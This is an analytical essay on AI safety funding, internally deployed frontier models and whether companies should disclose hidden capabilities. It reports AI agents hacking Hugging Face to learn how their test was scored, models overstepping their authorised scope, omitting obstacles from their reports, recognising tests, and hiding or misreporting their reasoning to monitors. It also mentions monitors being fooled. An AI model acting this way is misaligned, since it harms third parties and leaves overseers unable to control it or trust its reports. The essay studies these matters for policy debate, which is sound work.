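The last three lines add up to about $200 million, which OpenAI plans to spend on computing every day and a half. The companies that own the data centres invest even more. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle were on course to invest more in the third quarter of 2026 than their businesses brought in as cash. Not all of this spending builds dangerous capabilities. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped AI developers probably had access to less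 than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The rest went to other companies and to uses such as recommending videos.

Comparing spending on AI development with spending on protection doesn't show whether protection is underfunded, because the two need different resources. Training a model takes enormous numbers of chips, while the METR researcher who fooled Anthropic's monitors needed a few weeks and permission. Public evaluators may gain more from early access to a model than from a bigger budget. But a body with £66 million a year has to compete with AI companies for staff and cannot repeat many of the experiments that a developer runs.

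Promises of resources have also proved unreliable. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune reported the following May that the team had never received close to that amount and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for computing power. By then the team's two leaders had left and the company had dissolved the team.

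AI safety may soon receive much more money. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic recorded $2 billion of non-cash charges tied to a programme that matches employees' donations to charity. The employees choose the charities, and nobody has published how much will go to AI safety. A tenth of that sum would be twice what all philanthropists gave to the field in 2024. Organisations that depended on this money would be funded by shares in a company they would have to criticise.

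Gartner, a market research company, forecast that organisations would spend about $213 billion on computer security worldwide in 2025, roughly a thousand times the outside spending on AI safety. A hospital that buys better security protects its own records, so it has a reason to pay. Most of this spending is aimed at ordinary criminals, though it also hinders attackers who use AI. But nobody can buy private protection against an engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes its developer, because whatever prevents these disasters protects everyone, including people who paid nothing. Governments usually have to fund that kind of protection, and so far they have provided little money.

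Developers sometimes delay work as a precaution. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. Safety budgets never include this kind of delay, though it could easily cost more than the British institute does.

### What investors can see

Investment roughly followed the most visible capabilities in 2023, but in 2026 it mostly doesn't, unless "visible" means visible to customers. Investors can back coding agents because they sell well, without knowing that a model good at repairing software is probably also good at breaking into it. Friar listed cybersecurity among OpenAI's sources of growth two months after the company rated its best model Critical in that field. OpenAI presumably sells its cybersecurity products mainly to defenders, but a developer still has to guard the capability behind them.

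Investors also hear about the dangers more directly than most people do. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that AI could pose existential risks to humanity, and it still hopes to list at a value of about $1.4 trillion. An investor can believe the warning and buy the shares anyway. Someone who owns $1,000 of shares can lose at most $1,000 on them, however many people a disaster harms. Selling them would do almost nothing to prevent a disaster, and the seller would miss a good return if none happened.

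Shareholders who want Anthropic to spend more on safety will have little power to insist on it, because its seven founders will jointly control 50.1% of the votes on important matters. The company defends this arrangement as a way of reducing AI's risks. It might protect safety work from investors who think that work costs too much, but it also leaves the founders to decide how much to spend on it.

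Investors can judge AI research automation less well than any other capability, because Anthropic doesn't sell most of what its research agents do. The prospectus combines this work with other research, and the company doesn't disclose how it decides the split of computing between training, research and customers. The accounts show shareholders that Anthropic spent billions on research, but not how much went to agents that are helping to build the next Claude.

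## What happens when the most advanced models stay inside companies

Shareholders and other outsiders can't see how much research Anthropic's agents are doing. The fourth premise was that the progress that matters is becoming internal to companies and hard for outsiders to judge. It combines three conditions that can occur separately. A company may not release a model, so outsiders can't use it. It may not disclose the model's existence or abilities. Or it may publish the model's results, but few outsiders can tell how good they are.

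In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3 and published its test scores but did not release the model. Any subscriber can use GPT-6 Astra, but it refuses some questions about dangerous biology that GPT-Rosalind-6, which has the same weights, will answer. A machine-written proof may be free to download and still be incomprehensible to almost everyone who opens it.

Companies offer some models only to chosen partners. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases by four developers. It found that no model released publicly in the first five months of 2026 reached the EU or Britain late, but several, including Claude Mythos, GPT-5.5 Cyber and GPT-Rosalind, went only to selected organisations. A security company with access to Mythos can judge how well the model finds holes in software, but not how much it speeds up research at Anthropic. Restricted release therefore reveals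 more about hacking than about AI research automation. Governments can also limit access, and US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw both Mythos and its publicly available counterpart, Fable.

### How far ahead are the internal models?

The public-internal gap is the difference in ability or time between the best model a company uses internally and the best one it has released. It shrinks when the company releases its best model and grows again when staff start using the next one, so any measurement of it needs a date. No developer appears to publish regular measurements, so estimates have to rely on indirect evidence.

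One clue is how long outside testers have a model before its release. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen used Claude to compile these periods from public documents, with some checks by hand.

| Model | Release | Tester | Access before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | First access 4 weeks before |
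| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

These periods are minimums, since the company must have had a nearly finished model for at least that long. The real gap could be much longer. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it. The list also leaves out models whose developers never disclosed the period, so it may not be typical.

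Short access also limits what testers can learn. The EU's Code of Practice suggests at least 20 working days of access for most serious risks. Even specialists with access can find a model hard to judge. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time to develop.

System cards sometimes confirm that staff used a model before customers did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) has a separate section on internal deployment. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has deployed "externally" that meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement. An unreleased model could have met the threshold earlier, but this is a guess based only on the word "externally".

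The most direct evidence came five days later, when OpenAI proposed limits on AI development in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In that post, Jakub Pachocki published a chart of how well the company's models predict text before any later training in reasoning or conversation. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes the chart as running from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and one internal model, and Mowshowitz notes a further gap between those last two in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. OpenAI already had a better predictor of text than GPT-6.2 Astra, which it had just introduced to customers as its "new frontier model".

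The chart uses log-perplexity, the natural logarithm of the perplexity described earlier, and lower is better. OpenAI calculates it on a sample of its own code. A model's score can be converted into the average probability it gave to the correct next token, using a geometric average, which drops sharply when the model is confidently wrong.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token |
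|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| Model behind OpenAI's recent mathematical results | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

Pachocki associates these seemingly small differences with large changes in ability. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, GPT-4 could reason usefully step by step, and models scoring below 0.8 brought what he calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. Nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score, so the chart can show that an internal model is ahead, but not what it can do that the released model can't.

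Mowshowitz also mentions the researcher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the chart might be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. The internal model may also need months of further training before it is useful to staff. Other developers have mostly kept such figures to themselves, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* calls them closely guarded trade secrets. Microsoft supplied the figure for MAI-2 Base after OpenAI let it use the same test data. Mowshowitz thinks securities law may stop Anthropic from doing the same until 14 December, because it has just sold shares to the public.

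Staff at the leading companies probably use models that are usually a few weeks to several months ahead of what customers can buy. The same delay would leave customers further behind if progress sped up. METR estimates that Anthropic's recent pace of progress is 1.9 times the earlier pace. At that rate, a three-month delay between staff getting a model and customers getting it would contain as much progress as 5.7 months used to, so the gap in ability would nearly double.

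### What can go wrong before release

Car makers crash-test their cars before selling them because the main danger is to the people who will drive them. AI companies have often treated safety testing the same way, as a check before release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, argues that a powerful AI model is more like a dangerous pathogen, which can hurt people while it is still in the laboratory.

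METR described three hazards. Criminals or a foreign government might steal the model and use it without safeguards. Employees might misuse it, for ideological reasons or for gain. The model might also pursue goals its developers did not intend, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to computers outside the company's control. A test just before release can't prevent any of these from happening earlier.

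Theft is the hardest hazard to undo. A company can end the danger from internal use by switching the model off, but a thief can still take the weights. METR concluded that developers should secure their models before they train more powerful ones.

Stix and colleagues were mainly concerned with models that stay inside a company for a long time. They noted that an internal version may have different safeguards and permissions from the one customers get, and that the company can use it for its most valuable work, AI research. They acknowledged that there was no public evidence on whether companies check these versions less carefully. Their concerns led them to the two scenarios described earlier, in which a scheming system helps build its successors, or the company gains power without anyone outside noticing.

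The second scenario depends on secrecy. When a company's great advantage is public, its rivals have a reason to catch up, and legislators and voters have a reason to act, but if the advantage is secret, they may not respond until the company is too powerful for them to restrain. An unreleased model would be less dangerous in this respect if the public knew what it could do.

Both scenarios also depend on AI research speeding up inside the company. Pachocki attributes the rapid improvement on OpenAI's chart in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and computing, and a smaller part to automation. METR gave AI most of the credit at Anthropic, but it measured progress of all kinds, while the chart covers only pre-training. Pachocki does say that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's latest models, and that a rush of discoveries in pre-training is conceivable as soon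 as 2027. He doubts that safety work would keep up.

Stix and colleagues also expected companies to release fewer of their best systems, so that competitors could not use them. That has not clearly happened. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra even though it met the High threshold for self-improvement, so rivals can buy its help with their own research. AI companies also need the income. Anthropic pays for its research out of sales, and would have to find the money elsewhere if it withheld its best models. The known cases of withholding in 2026 had more to do with safety than with competition, but they have the same effect on what outsiders can see.

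### The signals that outsiders lose

Releasing a model produces a lot of free information about it. ChatGPT users, for example, found its mistake with "cranberry". Programmers compare a new coding agent with the last one, and rival developers run their own tests. Journalists can try the product instead of relying on the company's description. Much of this information is trivial, but some of it would show that an ability had improved suddenly or that a safeguard did not work.

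Only staff test an internal model. They may know it better than any customer would, but they usually must keep what they learn confidential and often own shares in the company. The public may also need to know about an ability to protect itself from it. METR used the example of image generators without the usual restrictions. If people know that AI can make a convincing photograph of anything, they can be suspicious of photographs, but if only a few users know, those users can deceive everyone else. Likewise, a hospital that hasn't heard how quickly AI can find flaws in its software has less reason to fix them quickly.

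The risk from images is small by the standard used here, but they show an advantage of visible capabilities. Fake videos do less damage because people have seen them and become suspicious, which can't happen with an ability that exists only inside a company.

### A break-in and a shelved model

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Unreleased models were responsible, according to the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to understand how their test would be scored.

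This is the clearest case so far of METR's third hazard, since the models harmed another company before any customer could use them. It shows that an unreleased model can affect people who have never heard of it, although nothing suggests that these models were seeking lasting power, and the damage was far from catastrophic.

It also shows that a company may not know what its own models are doing. The first public signal came when Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. In *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), Mills cites a researcher's view that agents produce so much activity that people can't realistically monitor them without using more AI. If so, even the companies may find it hard to see some of their internal models' capabilities.

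OpenAI later built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it was authorised to do. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time when run without the safeguards in its public version, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That would be a large improvement if it carried over to real work.

The next version did worse. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The system worked in one sense, because the company found the problem and customers never got the model. However, shelving a release does not determine whether staff may use the model or how well the company guards its weights, and the hazards METR describes depend on those two decisions.

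OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, and it showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than at work, so even a score of 0% for overstepping is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI disclosed these weaknesses itself, and outsiders probably would not have learned of them so soon otherwise.

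### Proofs from models that outsiders can't use

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released, The Next Web reported. Outsiders now knew the model existed, and their main difficulty was judging its work. Many of the manuscripts came with proofs written in Lean, a proof assistant, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. If a specialist needed a week to check each manuscript by hand, checking all of them would take about 14 years of work, although many specialists could divide it.

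OpenAI's staff saw the change much earlier. Pachocki writes that the company had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and that the stronger model's solutions arrived one after another in a single Slack thread. He and his colleagues could compare the new model with its predecessors as the results came in. Mathematicians outside the company got the finished papers, without the failed attempts that would show how often the model succeeds.

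Cost can also keep outsiders from reproducing a result. In September OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe fluid flow, using a non-public version of its tools. Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery* repeats a figure of $15 million and 10,000 AI systems for the effort. If that is right, few outsiders could afford to repeat the work even with the model.

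They also can't easily decide how much of the achievement to credit to the AI. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said that OpenAI reached its answer by the route he and Levent Alpöge were already following. Some people have accused OpenAI of using unpublished research that mathematicians shared with its tools, which the company strongly denies. A model that found the route alone would be more impressive than one that completed other people's plan, but the published solution would look much the same either way.

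On 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of a more famous conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and describes how prime numbers are spread along the number line. He had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, and Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* gives his estimate that it would fill more than 250,000 pages.

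Nobody will read the whole proof, but its correctness is no longer seriously in doubt. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published a day later, expressed "full confidence" in it. The groups checked that Alpöge had proved exactly the statement that experts had already examined in Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library. Dozens of people compiled the code successfully, and several independent programs, written in different programming languages, checked the result. A bug in one of these programs is unlikely to be in the others too, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

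Formal recognition will take longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved in late November, according to TecnoAndroid's *Ipotesi di Riemann, la dimostrazione con Claude passa i test Lean*. Its rules require publication, general acceptance among mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. Oxford's James Maynard pointed out that establishing a theorem does not necessarily explain why it is true, and someone must still find the essential ideas in the code.

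The proof is weaker evidence of Claude's abilities than the headlines suggest. Alpöge steered the work towards a promising approach and credited Claude with rapid progress near the end, so their contributions are hard to separate. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that his announcement did not name the version of Claude, although Mills describes it as an unreleased "research" version. Anthropic had said in August that it did not expect the methods Claude was then using on the problem to lead to a proof. The successful methods may have been different, but the company evidently did not foresee a proof within three months.

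The proof is a sign and not a cause under the test for drivers of catastrophic risk, since nobody can hurt anyone with a theorem about prime numbers. The sign is useful because mathematics and hacking both offer checkable rewards, so AI's abilities in the two may improve together. Most people can't make that inference from a news story about primes, but company insiders can, and they hear the news sooner. ETV Bharat reports that Alpöge texted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about the solution on the Sunday before he published it. Anthropic's shares began trading that Thursday, before the solution was public.

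### What staff told Axios

On 24 November Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Her sources were more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the debates, some of them outside the companies. They told her that the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones, and difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought the companies should stop releasing their best models, and others thought they should stop training new ones.

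Named sources support some of this. OpenAI's chart shows that it has a better base model than the one it sells, and the mathematical results came from models that the public can't use. Mills's sources also said that the most advanced models hide their reasoning or write misleading accounts of it for human monitors. OpenAI has acknowledged a milder form of this in a model it released. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its written reasoning.

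The strongest claims rest on the unnamed sources alone. No published test confirms that the internal models are "far more powerful", and the break-in at Hugging Face shows that control failed once, which doesn't prove that control is impossible. The sources number more than two dozen, which is a lot for a news story but a small part of the staff of two large companies, and people who are worried have more reason to talk to a journalist. Their fear that executives would choose profit over safety is a prediction. But people who helped to build these models know things that outsiders can't find out, and the companies did not dismiss their concerns.

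Leaks can replace some of the signals that a release would give. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* describes politicians responding almost at once. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said that Americans deserved to hear from the employees directly, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to delay action until the following year. But legislators can't test a leak as they could a released product, and they learn about a danger only when somebody decides to talk.

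### Is holding back safer?

Withholding a model prevents the most obvious misuse. A terrorist can't get laboratory advice from a model that only its developer's staff can use, and a criminal can't use it to find holes in a bank's software. Even a short delay before release may help if defenders can use the time to repair their systems. METR accepts that keeping a model's existence secret makes theft somewhat less likely, because thieves don't know what to look for.

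Withholding a model may also slow competitors, who could otherwise train their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. OpenAI says it has strengthened its protections against people who do this without permission. The effect may be larger than this, since the release of ChatGPT set off a race that Anthropic had tried to avoid by not releasing Claude.

This benefit shrinks when a company withholds a model but advertises what it can do. A rival that reads 722 mathematical papers learns that such a model is possible, which gives it a reason to spend more on building one. Even a rumour can prompt competition. According to ETV Bharat, OpenAI said it took up the Navier–Stokes problem after hearing that other researchers were close to solving it. When a model is advertised but withheld, outsiders face the competition that a release would cause without the chance to examine the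 model.

An Anthropic spokesperson gave Mills the main objection to relying on secrecy: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models. METR's three hazards support this. The table extends METR's argument by comparing how much of each hazard remains under five choices a company might make. The entries are judgements, and they assume the same quality of security and monitoring for all five.

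| The company's choice | Misuse by outsiders | Theft | Misuse by staff | Model pursuing unintended goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release the model to everyone | Highest | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Release it to approved partners | Much lower | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Use it only internally | Only through theft | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Train it, then store it unused | Only through theft | Remains | Very low | Mostly limited to training |
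| Don't train it | None | None | None | None |

Keeping a model inside the company instead of releasing it publicly directly lowers only one of the four dangers. That danger may be the most important one for biological weapons, because the people most likely to want a pathogen are outsiders. Internal use does little to prevent loss of control, since an AI system can help build its successor without having any customers. It may even make loss of control more likely if the company gives research agents the chips that would have served customers.

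The measures in the last two rows are a much greater sacrifice for a company than delaying a release, because it gives up the model's help with its own research. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and pointed to its recent delay in training a new model. Delaying training is the only kind of holding back that postpones all four dangers, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to notice, because there is no model yet to observe.

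## Whether disclosing hidden capabilities lowers risk

A company that keeps its best model to itself can still tell outsiders what the model can do. That might lower the risk of catastrophe, because governments, hospitals and other developers could prepare. It might also raise the risk, because rivals would learn what is possible and spend more to catch up. Most people who argue about this want to avoid a catastrophe but disagree about how large each effect is.

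### Christiano's argument

In the summer of 2023 Paul Christiano, whose research organisation had set up the evaluation team that later became METR, argued for publishing more test tasks, results and frank descriptions of AI agents' strengths and weaknesses. Some people who feared an AI takeover thought this would do more harm than good by drawing money into AI.

Christiano's first reply was that developers who underestimate a system protect it badly. A company decides how well to guard a model's weights by estimating what a thief could do with them. A company that wrongly thinks its models can't tell a test from real use will trust its tests too much. Later events support him, because OpenAI thought it had isolated the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Outside testers can correct some of these mistakes. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock,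 Moreno et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their safety filters. The testers found ways past the filters, and the companies used the findings to strengthen them.

He also expected governments to act on what they know AI can do. He thought that, without a dramatic incident, information about capabilities would influence policy more than investment. The record in 2026 is mixed. After a summer of break-ins, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI supported him, but President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* So far, publicity has changed what companies say more than it has changed federal law.

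Another of his premises was that the people already racing learn least from disclosure, because they work with the models every day. Good ideas also spread without publication. Within two months of GPT-3's release, several people independently discovered that the model did better if it wrote out its reasoning.

METR's November report on Anthropic supports the claim that outsiders have more to learn. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz points out that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anyone looking only at released models could have seen one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise the same pace as before. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.7 times. Infobae explains that METR's figure of 1.9 is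 higher because it includes unreleased models. So some of the best-informed outsiders were underestimating the pace. The report is weaker evidence of how much rivals would learn, because Anthropic removed the parts that might have taught them most.

Christiano's last premise was that investing earlier slows progress later. In 2023 developers were spending billions of dollars on making models larger and, he supposed, perhaps only millions on turning them into agents. That left many easy improvements to agents that developers could make once the money arrived, and making some of them early would leave fewer for later. Similarly, if AI companies bought every available chip this year, they could train larger models next year, but the following increase would have to wait for manufacturers to make more chips, and the one after that for new factories.

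### What a day is worth

Christiano put rough numbers on this last premise. Suppose that publishing information speeds up agents by one day now. Progress later then slows by *c* days, because people have already made the easy improvements. A day later on is worth *w* days now, since researchers will have dangerous systems to study and governments will be paying attention. Measured in today's days, the net effect is:

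net = w × c − 1

He guessed that *c* is 0.5 and *w* is 2, which makes the net effect zero. He was sympathetic to values of *c* from 0 to 0.9, and thought that *w* could be much more than 2. The middle column below uses his guess for *w*, and the other two show how much the answer depends on it.

| Days returned later (c) | A later day is worth 1 | A later day is worth 2 | A later day is worth 4 |
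|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

Over his range, a one-day speed-up therefore does anywhere from a full day of harm to 0.8 days of good. If the middle value is right, any benefit from better understanding comes without net harm from the speed-up.

He separately made what he called a wild guess that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities are 5 to 10 times the harm from the acceleration it causes. He also thought that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by tens of per cent. If it cut the risk by 30%, his ratio would imply that the acceleration raises the risk by 3% to 6%. He had no measurements behind these numbers and said the effect was hard to quantify, so they are most useful for showing which quantities the argument depends on.

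Some of those quantities have probably changed since 2023. Christiano's value for *c* assumed that agents were neglected, and he noted that it would be lower, perhaps negative, in an area that already gets heavy investment. Agents now bring in much of the industry's revenue, so fewer easy improvements are likely to remain. Better agents also help with the rest of AI research, so speeding them up may speed up other capabilities. The value of *w* has probably fallen, because the time when AI systems are dangerous enough to study directly has partly arrived, and a day now may be worth almost as much as a day next year.

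If *c* is now 0.2 and *w* is 1.5, for example, a day's speed-up loses 0.7 days. Those values are also guesses, but it is hard to argue in 2026 that acceleration does no harm. The case for disclosure now depends on whether people use what they learn to reduce the risk by more than the speed-up increases it.

### Would better agents be easier to watch?

Another reason Christiano was relaxed about speeding up agents was that he expected them to be fairly safe. In 2023, programmers built agents by wrapping a language model in ordinary software that split a task into steps. People could read the steps and see what the system was doing. He thought agents might become as useful as people before they showed any serious tendency to game their goals.

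Oliver Habryka, who helps run an online forum where people debate AI risk, expected companies to train agents end to end, rewarding them for the results of whole tasks in complicated environments. He thought the models would then learn to do more of their planning internally, where nobody could read it. He considered this among the worst ways to build AI for anyone who wanted to check its behaviour, and predicted that the reasoning models write down would become a less faithful account of how they reach their answers.

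Habryka was mostly right about the training. Reasoning models such as o3 learned from huge numbers of scored attempts. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's perplexity chart as evidence that almost all of the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from training after the first stage. Agents also began to cheat well before they matched people at most work. Christiano was right that agents would keep writing out their steps in ordinary language, which is still one of the best ways to catch them misbehaving. But that advantage is shrinking. OpenAI acknowledges in *People must remain in control of the future* that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable, and Pachocki expects current methods of checking their behaviour to become less effective as models improve.

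This weakens the claim that better agents are safer, but the argument for sharing information does not depend on that claim. Habryka himself thought that publishing what language models can do was good overall. If people can no longer learn much by reading an agent's reasoning, they have to rely more on tests of what it can do, which makes the test results more valuable.

### Kokotajlo and the case against secrecy

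Christiano was writing about tests of models that people could mostly use for themselves. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, took up the harder case of a model that a company hides, in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defined AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task.

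Kokotajlo predicted that the leaders of the first such project would keep their system secret for months while using it to build a better one, because they would fear public anger, competitors and being shut down. A few dozen people would have to work out whether the system was trustworthy, and an equally small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. He thought the most likely result was a dangerous system that this group believed to be safe. Even if the system were safe, the group would have unprecedented power over everyone else.

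Kokotajlo guessed that the usual gap between a new capability and its announcement was three to nine months. The Indian Express reports that METR's November review listed three unreleased Anthropic models. One finished training in July, one in August to September, and one in September to October. When METR published the review on 5 November, the oldest had been finished for at least three months, the low end of Kokotajlo's range. The public also learned something about these models from the review before their release.

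He once thought openness would make companies race harder. He changed his mind because he came to believe they were already racing about as hard as they could, and that the Chinese government would find out about hidden capabilities anyway. He compares such secrecy to that of the Manhattan Project, which hid the atomic bomb from most of the US Congress, who might have restrained the project, but not from Soviet spies.

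Kokotajlo did not want companies to publish their weights. He proposed that:

- once a company's models reach certain benchmark scores, it would publish its best internal results;
- at least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to the models it uses internally;
- it would publish a safety case, a structured argument that its systems are not endangering the public, and keep it up to date;
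- its staff could criticise the safety case in public without asking permission.

He thought this could put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the models. He also said he was less confident in the particular policies than in the case against secrecy.

One reader objected that the proposals would greatly speed up rivals. The published results would show rivals which lines of research work and help them raise very large investments, and access to the models would let them train their own models on the answers. The researchers might also need versions of the models without the usual refusals, which developers had been unwilling to give even to academics.

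A defender of the proposals answered that a company that publishes first, on its own, helps its competitors and gets little in return. If every company must publish, the question is whether a closer race leads the industry as a whole to spend less on safety. The defender suspected that insiders and investors already know most of what is happening, while everyone else can dismiss rumours as hype. The objector accepted that safety spending would probably rise, but put the chance that public pressure would do more harm than good at between 2% and 20%. They also worried that a transparency rule might pass secrets from careful companies to reckless ones.

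How much a disclosure helps rivals depends on what it contains. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed what agents at four companies might do without permission, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. Anthropic, however, redacted much of METR's later review of Anthropic's pace of progress. Companies can evidently describe their models' abilities, and even some misbehaviour, without revealing much about how to train a better model. The objection that disclosure helps rivals is therefore stronger against publishing the causes of fast progress than against publishing what a model can do, although impressive results can still attract money to rivals.

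### Should rivals know where they stand?

Even if disclosure gave away no research secrets, it would tell companies how close they are to each other. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager built a formal model of a race for a technology that gives the winner a large advantage. Each developer can cut corners on safety to improve its chance of winning, but doing so raises the chance of a disaster. The researchers compare races in which nobody knows the developers' capabilities, each developer knows only its own, or everyone knows everyone's.

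An earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman assumed that the most capable developer always wins the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues added a number for how much a developer's capability affects its chance of winning. At zero, all developers are equally likely to win, whatever they do. As the number rises, the more capable developer becomes more likely to win.

Under a standard formula from the economics of contests, a developer twice as capable as its rival has a 2^d / (2^d + 1) chance of winning, where *d* is the decisiveness. That chance is 50% when *d* is 0, 67% when it is 1, 89% when it is 3 and 99.9% when it is 10.

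When luck mostly decides the race, cutting corners helps so little that no developer does it, whatever it knows about the others. As a lead in capability matters more, the risk almost always rises. At first it is highest when capabilities are private, because a developer that can't see its rivals' capabilities may wrongly believe it is behind and take risks to catch up. The risk is highest when capabilities are public only if a tiny lead nearly guarantees victory, because two developers that know they are almost level then have a strong reason to cut corners.

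Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the losers contribute to the chance of a disaster. Weaker developers then become more careful, since their choices matter even if they lose, but every developer benefits less from its own caution. The second effect is stronger, so the overall risk rises. They suggest that policymakers in that situation should pay more attention to the leading developers, for example by sharing safety knowledge with them. They also warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including theirs.

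A lead in today's AI race is probably not decisive enough to make public knowledge of capabilities the most dangerous case. Several companies have overtaken one another in the past two years, which suggests that a small lead doesn't guarantee much. That could change if AI research became self-sustaining, because a small lead might then grow until nobody could close it. At that point, letting rivals compare their progress might be dangerous, just when governments most needed to know about it. A confidential report to a regulator would avoid some of this problem, since competitors need not learn anything from it.

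The model also includes only the developers, with no government that might stop the race or public that might demand that it be stopped. It therefore leaves out the benefits of disclosure that mattered most to Christiano and Kokotajlo. It can show when disclosure makes a race more reckless, but not whether disclosure would help anyone end one.

### What the laws require

The main laws on internal deployment provide information, mostly to regulators, but don't give outsiders access to a model or help them judge it.

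The table draws on *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, which describes the rules as of January 2026, and on Charnock and colleagues for the EU's incident deadlines. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU's Code of Practice sets out how companies that sign it can comply with the AI Act.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
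| Plan for the risks of internal use | Public | Public | High-level plan for the model's whole life cycle, for regulators |
| Report on internal use | Confidential summary every quarter | Confidential summary every quarter | No fixed schedule; a detailed report is due when a model goes on the market |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

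New York requires large developers to register and renew every two years, which California does not. New York's law lacks California's protections for employees who report dangers. Both states require a public report on a model only when the developer makes it available to someone else. The public might therefore learn nothing specific about a model the developer keeps in-house, even if the regulator receives a summary every quarter.

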